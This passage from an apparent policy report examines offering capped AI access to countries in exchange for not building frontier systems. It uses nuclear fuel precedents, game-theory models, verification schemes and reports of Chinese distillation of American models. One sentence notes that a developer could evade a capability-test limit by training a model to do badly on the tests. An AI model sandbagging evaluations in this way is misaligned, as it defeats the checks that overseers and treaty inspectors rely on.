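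Voigt estimated that American enrichment was $20 to $30 cheaper per unit than European enrichment. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 100,000 units a year, so a utility that switched to European enrichment would pay roughly $2 million to $3 million more each year, a premium of about a quarter to a third over the American price. This premium is not a reliable measure of what security of supply was worth to the Germans. Voigt conceded that the West German government had pressed its utilities to buy from Urenco, and Euratom officials told the Americans that spare capacity in European plants was the main reason for the cancellations.

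The losses were also smaller than they first seem. Foreign customers cancelled eight contracts in the year to June 1979, but 129 contracts worth $13 billion remained. In a letter to the NRC, the Department of Energy (1979) noted that four of the lost contracts were for reactors that the customer had cancelled or delayed. The other four were with customers who still needed fuel and went elsewhere for it. But many of the customers who stayed would have had to pay a penalty to leave.

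American companies' share of the non-communist world's reactor exports fell from 86 per cent in 1970 to 1973 to less than half in 1974 to 1979, according to GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980). The United States also lost its near-monopoly on enrichment and had to compete with European and Soviet plants. GAO could not determine how much the non-proliferation rules contributed, because technology, price and politics also influenced customers. Price was a problem by 1984, when the Energy Department was promising to cut its enrichment charge to $135 a unit or less, while Urenco's costs were about $90. Plants across the market could produce 41.5 million units in 1985, nearly twice the demand of about 22 million.

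### Fuel for Tarapur

In a 30-year agreement signed with India in 1963, the United States government agreed to supply enriched uranium for the two American-built reactors at India's Tarapur power station, and India agreed to use no other enriched uranium there until 1993. The Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of U.S. Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), a debate in the lower house of India's parliament, gives India's side of what followed.

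Fuel deliveries to India began to run late after 1975. A minister told the Lok Sabha (1978) that one shipment due in September 1977 had waited while Congress considered the new Act. President Carter promised India's parliament in January 1978 that the fuel would come. After the Act passed, India argued that a domestic law could not change an agreement already in force. In June 1980 Carter overruled the NRC to approve two more shipments, but by April 1981 only one had arrived. The Americans then said that their laws prevented them from promising any more fuel and suggested ending the agreement amicably.

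India did not want that, because it hoped to keep the agreement's advantages until 1993. In July 1982 Washington proposed that France take over the supply on the same terms. By October, India's foreign minister was telling the upper house that France had accepted India's right to reprocess the fuel but wanted some safeguards to continue after 1993, which India rejected (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). French fuel arrived in May 1983.

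France was a less independent supplier than it looked. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* argued that India had breached the 1963 agreement and that the United States could still suspend the deliveries France was making in its place. France also stopped supplying uranium in 1993, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993), and some Indian officials thought it was trying to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rediff's *Russian fuel for Tarapur within NSG guidelines* (2006) reports that in March 2006 India was defending a new supply from Russia against American objections.

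The American pressure did not achieve its purpose, at least during the dispute. India refused to sign the treaty or open its other facilities, and said it would keep Tarapur running whatever happened. It responded mainly by changing suppliers. But the cut-off gave every other customer an example of a 30-year promise that failed after about 15 years. It also showed the danger of an exclusive contract, since India had agreed not to arrange the alternative supply it later needed.

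### When AI companies withdraw access

So far, withdrawing AI access has moved customers between existing models more than it has started new projects. OpenAI had never officially served China, but many Chinese developers used its models anyway until it began blocking their requests in July 2024. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, which already had their own models, offered those developers free usage and help with switching. The block gave Chinese AI companies customers they might otherwise have had to win on quality, much as the 1974 closure did for Urenco and Eurodif.

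A supplier can also cut off a customer over its ownership. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. It bought access to Claude through other companies and offered its users a discount on a Google model. After Anthropic barred firms with majority Chinese ownership that September, ByteDance removed Claude from its programming tool, Trae. In the month it removed Claude, ByteDance also released a model for programming, but it had been building AI models for years.

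The US government's order of June 2026 was more serious for anyone designing an offer to states, because it affected friendly countries that had broken no rule. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, which gave governments little time to respond. It is too early to know whether the order led any state to start a frontier project.

A nuclear customer had much more time to react to a cut-off than an AI customer would. Neff and Jacoby calculated that most major nuclear countries could run their reactors for three to six years after losing their uranium supply, using stocks and fuel already being processed. Losing enrichment services would also take years to affect electricity generation. An AI customer has no stock of answers, and its service stops as soon as the supplier refuses its requests. The promise of supply it receives therefore has to be more reliable than the nuclear one was,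 or it needs some substitute for the stock.

### Several suppliers

A supplier can make its promise believable only by giving up some of its power to break it. The American officials who urged reliability in 1974 also valued their leverage over customers that had to come back for more fuel.

The simplest protection for a customer is to buy from more than one supplier, as West German utilities did by ordering from Urenco and the Soviet Union. This works only if the suppliers are unlikely to stop at the same time. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off a customer. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent. If 8 of those 10 percentage points come from the risk that a government controlling both suppliers stops them together, the chance of losing both is just over 8 per cent.

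The American AI companies are closer to the second case, since the US government intervened with both Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. Buying from both protects a customer against a decision by either company, but much less against an order from that government. Protection against such an order requires a supplier in another country, which at the frontier usually means China. This is a problem for a supplier that wants few frontier projects, because its customers can be fully independent only if at least one project is outside its government's control. Open-weight models provide some of the same protection without a contract, but they are usually weaker.

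### A second source for the same model

A second source is another company that is allowed to supply the same product. Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini showed in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988) why a monopolist might invite such competition. Customers who must spend money before they can use a product will worry that the monopolist will raise its price afterwards. A second producer limits the price, which persuades them to make that initial investment. Intel, for example, licensed other companies to make its early processors, partly because IBM wanted more than one source.

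Suppose that adopting an AI system costs a ministry 30, that access is then worth 50 a year for two years, and that each year's service costs the supplier 10. After the ministry has spent the 30, a monopolist can charge 50 each year. The ministry foresees this and does not adopt, so the supplier earns nothing. If a second company is allowed to run the model from the second year, competition brings that year's price down to about 10. The ministry gains 40 in the second year, which covers its adoption cost, and the supplier earns 40 in the first.

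For AI, the second company would need permission to run the model but would not have to learn how to train one, so the arrangement would spread less knowledge than Intel's licences did. Anthropic already sells Claude through other companies' clouds, but those companies are American, so a government order can reach them too. A host in Switzerland or Singapore would be more independent if its government could lawfully refuse an American demand to stop. Tarapur is a warning, since France replaced the United States as supplier and then raised one of the same demands. A second source also needs the model's weights, which gives thieves another target and puts another company in charge of the filters.

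### Weights held in trust

The supplier could instead leave an encrypted copy of the weights with a neutral third party, which would release it if the supplier stopped service without good cause. This would be the nearest thing to a nuclear fuel bank. Unlike fuel, the copy would never run out, but it would go out of date. A copy of last year's model would keep a tax office running but would not satisfy a state that had given up its project in return for access to the frontier. The supplier would therefore have to deposit each new version, and the customer would need enough chips to run it.

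The third party should release the weights to an approved operator that would keep the filters in place, not to the customer. A customer with the weights could remove the cap, so a state might provoke a cut-off to get them. Someone also has to decide quickly whether a cut-off was justified, because a hospital that relies on the service cannot wait months for arbitration. One solution is to start the backup service automatically and settle the dispute afterwards, unless the supplier can show evidence of serious misuse. None of this would work if the supplier's government could forbid the release, so the copy of the weights has to be outside its territory from the start.

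### Machines in the customer's country

Running the supplier's system on machines inside the customer's country protects against a cut-off only if the supplier cannot switch the system off remotely. If the system needs a new authorisation every week, the customer can keep using it for only up to a week after a cut-off. The supplier could extend the authorisation to a year, but then it could take up to a year to stop a customer from misusing the system.

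Local machines also give the customer leverage over the supplier. A state that loses its service might seize the hardware and try to extract the weights, which gives the supplier a good reason not to cut it off. But the same risk will make the supplier reluctant to install its best model outside closely allied countries, and the supplier's government may forbid it. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models to most countries. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, so a customer that had planned around it would have had to revise its plans within months.

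### Treaties, notice and compensation

The 1963 Tarapur agreement, which India's foreign minister said had the force of a treaty, did not survive a change in American law. A treaty on AI access would therefore be more convincing if the supplier's legislature also passed a law exempting existing customers from later restrictions, with a short list of exceptions. A later legislature could repeal that law, but it would have to do so openly.

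A long notice period might be easier to keep. In 1979 the Energy Department proposed export licences that would always run five years ahead, to match its new fuel contracts. An AI customer could have a similar rolling right to service, including new versions of the model. If a frontier project takes three years, a customer given three years' notice could start its own and finish at about the time its access ended. With only one year's notice, it would have no frontier system for two years. The supplier would still need to cut off a customer that was using the system to attack others, preferably with an independent body confirming the reason within days.

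The supplier could also deposit money with a third party, who would pay it to the customer after an unjustified cut-off. In the worked example, a cut-off takes the builder from a gain of 30 to a loss of 20, so a payment of 50 would fully compensate for it, however likely the cut-off was. This suits commercial users fairly well, but an army or a power grid that loses its defences during a crisis cannot buy them back with the money. For those uses, the supplier would have to provide a backup that was already running.

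## Deciding whether access requires a promise not to build

A builder that asks for a firm promise of supply may have to promise in return not to start a frontier project. This condition makes the same access a stronger deterrent, because a builder that breaks its promise loses the service. But an offer with this condition is no longer open to everyone.

An open offer is much simpler to run because the supplier needs no inspectors and nobody has to decide whether a university's training run counts as a frontier project. Countries that would refuse on principle to renounce a technology can still sign up, and their banks and hospitals keep the service whatever their defence ministries do. The drawback is that the supplier also serves builders, which can fall back on access if their projects fail.

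Requiring a promise not to build works only if builders believe the supplier would cut off access when a country breaks it. Doing so would cut off hospitals and schools over a decision they had no part in, lose the supplier revenue, and give the country more reason to finish its project. A builder may reasonably guess that the supplier will find an excuse not to. The requirement also shuts out countries that already have projects, unless they stop or the supplier makes an exception for them, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the five states that had tested weapons. And the countries most willing to promise are those that were never going to build, because they give up nothing by promising.

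The supplier could offer a basic service to everyone and reserve the newest model, reserved capacity and the best defensive tools for countries that don't build competing frontier projects. In the worked example, conditional access had to be worth more than 10 to stop the builder, and open access more than 20. If the basic service is worth 12, the conditional part has to add more than 4, for a total of just over 16. The supplier has to provide more than under a purely conditional offer, but its threat to withdraw the conditional part is easier to believe because hospitals would still have the basic service.

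The same bargain might be illegal between companies. Competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts deals in which an established firm rewards a potential rival for staying out of its market. A government would probably have to make the offer to companies itself or exempt it from these laws.

### Trading older discoveries for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, asked when a conditional bargain between two rival states would hold with nobody to enforce it. Their paper is a July 2022 draft marked "preliminary" on its title page, and the Centre for the Governance of AI's page for it lists no later version.

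In the model, two states accumulate discoveries about AI, and one of them starts ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause a failure, such as an accident with a new system, that harms both states. Any new discovery by the state in front could produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, but nobody knows in advance which discovery will do so. In every later period, the state that got there first receives a benefit and the other takes a loss.

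Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. The two states split the benefit of what they both know, while the leader keeps all the benefit of what it alone knows. At the end of each period, the leader can share some of its knowledge with the laggard.

In this bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share the final discovery, the one that produces transformative AI. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard ever does research, both go back to racing permanently, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger.

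Under the bargain, the leader is sure of reaching transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is experimenting.

### Why the gap can be too small or too large

A laggard close behind the leader has a good chance of winning a race, so it may not want to give that chance up. If the gap is large, the leader has little to fear from a race, so it may prefer to keep its discoveries to itself. Whether any gap satisfies both depends largely on how much ordinary discoveries are worth.

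If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops doing research even without a bargain, so a larger gap is safer. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary discoveries are worth more, the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is. The leader will then share only if the laggard is close enough to worry it, or if the leader badly wants to avoid the failures the laggard would cause. When the laggard's closeness is the reason for sharing, the bargain works only at a middling distance, which they call the Goldilocks effect. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, the bargain fails whatever the gap.

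In the paper's numerical case, research produces a discovery in 40 per cent of periods, and each new discovery has a 10 per cent chance of producing transformative AI. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period. The winner gains 1 per period and the other state loses 4. Each state that does research causes failures that reduce both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per period, and a payoff one period away counts for 95 per cent of the same payoff now.

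| Discoveries the laggard is behind | Its chance of winning an open race | Does the laggard keep the bargain? | Does the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |

The choices in the table are Stafford and Trager's results, and the chances of winning follow from their assumptions. A laggard that stays out of the race saves 1.25 per period in research and failures, but gives up its chance of receiving 1 per period forever instead of losing 4. When the laggard is one discovery behind, that chance is worth more than the saving. The leader can break the bargain by keeping a discovery to itself, which earns it 0.9 per period instead of 0.45 until the laggard catches up. If it were three discoveries ahead, the leader would do this and accept the race.

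Lowering the stakes doesn't help. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the bargain however far behind it was, but the leader would never share, because it no longer feared losing enough.

Nobody can count discoveries in real AI research, so the figure of 2 can't be applied directly. But a supplier dealing with many builders will find some further behind than others, and the same terms are unlikely to suit them all. The builders far behind have the most to worry about, since the supplier has the least reason to keep its promises to them.

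### Why payments can fail where sharing works

Stafford and Trager also let the leader pay the laggard money. Payments fail in some cases where sharing works, because the laggard's knowledge stops growing while the leader's continues to grow. Suppose the laggard starts one year behind, falls back another year each year, and could no longer mount a serious race from four years behind. The leader would stop paying at that point. Foreseeing this, the laggard would start racing at three years behind, while it still can. The leader, foreseeing that, would stop paying at two. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so the deal never starts.

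Sharing knowledge keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard constant, so the laggard can always return to the race. Its advantage over payments is greatest when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. When discoveries come slowly, payments can last long enough to be worth accepting, and Stafford and Trager found some cases in which only payments work.

In a footnote, they mention but do not model another form of compensation: letting the laggard use the technology without learning how it works, for example through an API. Capped access looks more like money than like shared knowledge here, because a customer that relies on the service does not get much better at building AI. Its threat to start a project therefore weakens every year, and so does the supplier's reason to treat it well.

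One advantage of access over a cash payment is that customers usually pay for it, so a supplier may keep serving a profitable customer long after it stops fearing that customer as a rival. Access may also teach the customer enough to keep its threat to build a frontier model credible, but a supplier that wants few frontier projects will try to prevent that. The more the supplier succeeds, the more the customer needs protection from outside the bargain, such as a second company that can run the model or a copy of the weights in another country.

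### Cheating on the bargain

In one version of the model, the bargain can hold even though the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. A laggard that cheats cannot use its secret discoveries openly, and a failure would reveal the cheating. Under some assumptions, the laggard still gains by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. But if transformative AI is likely to take a long time, or if failures are common or harmful, the laggard does better by keeping its promise.

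In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. The leader then shares one older discovery at fixed intervals. This arrangement can also work, but bad luck can end it. If the leader makes no discoveries for long enough, it runs out of things to share, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

Stafford and Trager see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example of such a bargain. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to states without them. Several of those states could have built weapons within years and objected to giving up that option for nothing in return. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to promise them peaceful nuclear technology.

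Historians disagree about to what extent this was a bargain. Stafford and Trager cite Dane Swango, who argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up weapons, and that it also helped some that stayed outside the treaty. According to research by Rebecca Gibbons that they also cite, after India's 1974 nuclear explosion most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and the prospect of assistance persuaded some states to join.

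### Sharing the prize with the loser

Making access conditional on a promise not to build is meant to stop a builder from starting. In other models, the race has already begun and the question is what would slow it down. Some of these models support paying the loser even though it raced.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that can each deploy AGI first. Suppose safe AGI is worth 200 to the first state and nothing to the other, deploying it costs 20, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 1,000. The first state expects to gain 160 from the prize, lose 200 from the catastrophe and spend 20 on deployment, for a net loss of 60. The other state expects to lose 200 from the catastrophe. Each would therefore rather deploy first, even though both expect to lose from deployment. If the catastrophe were twice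 as bad, each state would be 200 worse off, but going first would still be better by 140. The danger does not affect the race because neither state can escape it by waiting.

In this example, giving the second state 44 per cent of the prize is enough to make going first no better than going second. Tan also derives the share needed to make states wait until deployment benefits them jointly, which is just under 48 per cent here. That share approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse, and an equal split removes the reason to race.

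Capped access could provide another country with a large share of AI's economic value while the supplier gives up little, since the supplier can still use its own system. It could not provide half of a military advantage. The larger difficulty is that the winner has to deliver what it promised after it has won. In Tan's model the winner dominates the loser completely, and a state in that position could ignore any treaty it had signed.

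*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the loser keeps more of the benefits, a mutual pause is stable even if the states expect a less severe catastrophe. But under some assumptions the leader pauses while the laggard races, because the pause gives the laggard a chance to overtake. A supplier may therefore need the no-build condition most when it slows down for safety.

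In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs also rush because each bears only some of the danger it creates, and sharing the prize would not change that.

These models imply opposite treatment of a builder that tries and fails. It loses its benefits in the bargain between leader and laggard but receives them under prize sharing, because a state that knows it will benefit even if it fails has less reason to rush. Requiring a promise not to build is therefore better suited to countries that have not started, where the aim is to prevent a project. For a state already close to the frontier, a guaranteed share may do more good than the threat of losing access, since the state has little use for the supplier's system and is unlikely to stop building to keep it.

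### The Emirati promise and the Saudi refusal

American companies can export reactors and their fuel only to countries that have signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, supporters in Congress came to call this promise, combined with more intrusive inspections, the "gold standard". The Emirates later built four power reactors bought from South Korea.

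The Emirates' agreement with the United States is the closest nuclear practice has come to granting access in return for a clear promise not to build. It is weak evidence that such promises stop projects, because the Emirates had no enrichment programme to give up. They can also seek to revise the agreement if a neighbour obtains looser terms from the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

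Few other countries wanted the same deal. Jordan would not give up enrichment, and its talks with Washington stalled. In its 2014 agreement, Vietnam said only that it intended to buy fuel on the international market.

Saudi Arabia held out longer and demanded more. J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* reports that it insisted on keeping the right it claims under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to enrich uranium. It also had a military reason to keep the option of enriching. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Mirage* notes that Saudi Arabia had said repeatedly since 2011 that it would match Iran's capabilities.

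In November 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that its nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia would not meet the gold standard, and the two governments signed it on 22 July 2026. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, the agreement was expected to come into force that month. Under the 30-year agreement, the two countries will study for two years whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would be commercially viable. If the study finds that it would, American companies could build the plant, according to PBS's *Critics warn U.S. nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia could fuel proliferation*.

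The inspections are looser as well. In most of its agreements, the United States expects the partner to adopt the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Saudi Arabia instead accepted a bilateral arrangement that covers only installations under the agreement, not any other nuclear plants the country builds. President Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel, but the text of the agreement does not mention this condition.

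The United States has also eased its position on South Korean enrichment. South Korea's 2015 agreement made enrichment subject to American consent, even though the country is a major reactor builder that supplied the Emirates. In November 2025, Washington said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian use. By September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment was citing this support, along with the Emirati clause, as a reason other countries might ask for the terms Saudi Arabia got.

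So the country that accepted the condition early got the strictest terms, while one that refused for years got looser ones. A builder watching this would learn to refuse. The Emirati clause reduces the unfairness, but it also lets one exception undo a promise already made. *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, asks whether the Emirates will now want the same looser terms, and what the next buyer will ask for.

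Washington had a reason to give way. According to Steptoe's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, Saudi Arabia would probably turn to China or another supplier with fewer conditions if the agreement collapsed. American companies would lose the business, and the United States would lose influence over the programme. An American AI supplier faces the same pressure wherever a Chinese company offers a good model without requiring a promise not to build. The American supplier can keep that condition only if its system is better by enough that customers will accept it, or if it is prepared to lose some customers.

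An AI supplier that wants the condition to last should probably publish one set of terms and extend any later concession to every signatory. Because the supplier could not make a concession to one country alone, it would find requests for concessions easier to refuse. The rule also reassures the first countries to sign that they will not get the worst deal.

### What the promise would have to say

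A promise not to build a frontier system is too vague to enforce. The simplest rule is a limit on the computing operations used to train a model, such as the 10^27 in Forethought's plan or the 10^24 in MIRI's. But a country could download an open-weight model that took 9 × 10^26 operations to train and add 2 × 10^26 of its own. The result would exceed Forethought's limit only if the rule counted the operations someone else had already done.

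A fixed limit also weakens as methods improve, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. MIRI's proposal therefore lets a technical body lower its limits immediately when delay would be dangerous, for 30 days unless the member states' council objects. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty text, accept that many of its numbers need further study. Customers may be less willing to sign a promise that can later become stricter.

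The rule could restrict a model's abilities instead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an agreement that caps computer code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. That targets the ability most likely to help a country catch up. But it would also rule out a good national programming model, which many countries would want for ordinary reasons. A developer could also evade the test limit by training a model to do badly on the tests.

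The promise has to cover more than the government's own laboratories. Otherwise a state could let a private company build the system, rent chips abroad, or pay for a project in a country that had not signed. MIRI's draft forbids members and their citizens from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere. This severely restricts researchers. A supplier that only wants to prevent frontier projects could settle for banning the funding and hosting of large training runs.

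The promise also has to cover unreleased models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can race or hold back to let safety research catch up. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Similarly, a country that had promised not to deploy a frontier system could finish one in secret and announce it once the country no longer needed access.

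### Checking it

Chips are the easiest thing to check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many steps in making advanced chips are each carried out by only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Under its scheme, companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, and auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres were using their chips. One method is to send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

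MIRI would go further by having members gather their chips into declared clusters and let inspectors verify what the chips are used for. Auditors would work inside some organisations and interview researchers, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. Inspectors could demand access within 24 hours if they had a credible suspicion. This is a lot to ask of a country whose only reward is cheaper AI, so a supplier should keep such measures for countries with enough chips to attempt a frontier project. Most countries have far too few, and records of chip sales would be enough for them.

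The chip proposal estimates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, which might be possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of today's leading chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. Such a run would be very hard to hide. A run at Forethought's limit is 200 times smaller. Over the same time and with equally efficient chips, it would need about 25 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre could supply. A lower limit catches a project earlier but requires inspectors in many more buildings.

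Inspection also gets harder over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start, but less than six after two years, because both countries keep adding chips. A government with less time to react must spend more on monitoring, and after about 19 months in Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

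These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and a supplier of capped access would not normally be pausing. But its customers would still accumulate chips, and a country with more chips can reach any fixed limit sooner after deciding to break its promise. Capped access could reduce this risk, because the model runs on the supplier's machines and customers need fewer chips of their own. A supplier could make this part of the bargain by offering more computing through its service to countries that import fewer advanced chips. However, customers worried about being cut off would want more chips of their own.

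### Breaking the promise and leaving

The grim trigger in Stafford and Trager's model, which permanently cuts off a country that breaches the agreement, would be a poor rule for a real service. A country might exceed the limit by mistake, or an inspector might be wrong, and a country cut off permanently would have nothing to gain by stopping. A supplier could instead withdraw access in steps, starting with the newest model and the reserved capacity, and restore it once inspectors confirmed that the project had ended. An independent body should decide whether a breach occurred, since a supplier that also sells AI has a commercial interest in accusing its rivals.

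A country will also want to know how it can leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea used that clause in 2003. MIRI's agreement would give a departing state 12 months to help disable its chip clusters, and would still allow sanctions or sabotage if it then raced for superintelligence. Few countries would sign that in return for access alone. A milder rule would require the same notice from both sides, such as three years before the supplier could end the service or the customer could start a project. The customer would keep its access during its notice period only if inspectors could confirm that it had not begun early.

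## Checking whether access helps a rival to build

A country that keeps its promise not to build can still find building easier when it leaves the agreement years later, because access to the supplier's system has helped it in the meantime. This help is called leakage. The country's companies can train their own models on the supplier's outputs, and its engineers can use the supplier's AI to write code and plan experiments. The country also gains trained staff, and perhaps data centres, that a frontier project could take over. Even a little leakage can spoil an offer. In the earlier worked example, unconditional access stopped the builder, but the builder would have gone ahead if its project had become slightly more than an eighth cheaper.

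### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the word once had a narrower technical meaning, but most people now use it for any training on a stronger model's outputs. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models.

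Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation for a story that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly. The university researchers warned that developers who relied too much on distillation would be left waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

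A cap gives some protection, because a student can't learn directly from answers that the filter blocks. But the student has no filter of its own. Its owner gets a generally more capable model and can then train it on whatever the supplier withheld.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, and disguised their requests by sending them through resellers called "transfer stations". The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and say it makes training a frontier model much faster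 and cheaper.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, Anthropic was reporting five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

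Chinese officials don't deny that their companies distil. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, but in a paper from April 2025 its researchers had described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material.

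It seems clear that large-scale distillation took place, but the details are less certain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and nobody outside the company has checked its counts. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for later versions of V3, but not for R1.

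### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

The American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published counts can't settle this because, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, they do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector.

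The timing fits the official's claim poorly. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that wants tighter controls, tracks the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 tests. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. It then grew to about 9 by November 2025, while the alleged campaigns were under way. SCSP later put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. Much of the narrowing therefore probably came before the campaigns the agencies describe. But Chinese developers may have distilled earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have grown more in 2025 without distillation. SCSP itself cautions that convergence does not show what caused it.

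People who train models say that distillation matters less than it did. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, explains that it mainly helps at an early stage, when a developer shows the model examples of good reasoning, or when a model moves into a new field. A lot of work follows, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. A developer at the AI company Zyphra also writes, in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Zyphra distils because it is much cheaper than paying people to write examples. Lambert works on open models and Zyphra distils, so neither source is neutral, but both have first-hand knowledge of the process.

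The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that training on Fable 5's outputs had any effect on K3.

### What a student model gains

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the most useful attempt to measure the gain. It looks at how versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 performed after developers trained them on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The tests cover a school mathematics competition (AIME), other competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

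| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on GPQA. The computing saved varies in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the initial training needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore copy it with far less computing. For broad ability, Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation cuts the computing needed several-fold, but by less than the roughly tenfold advantage that leading American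 companies had over many Chinese ones.

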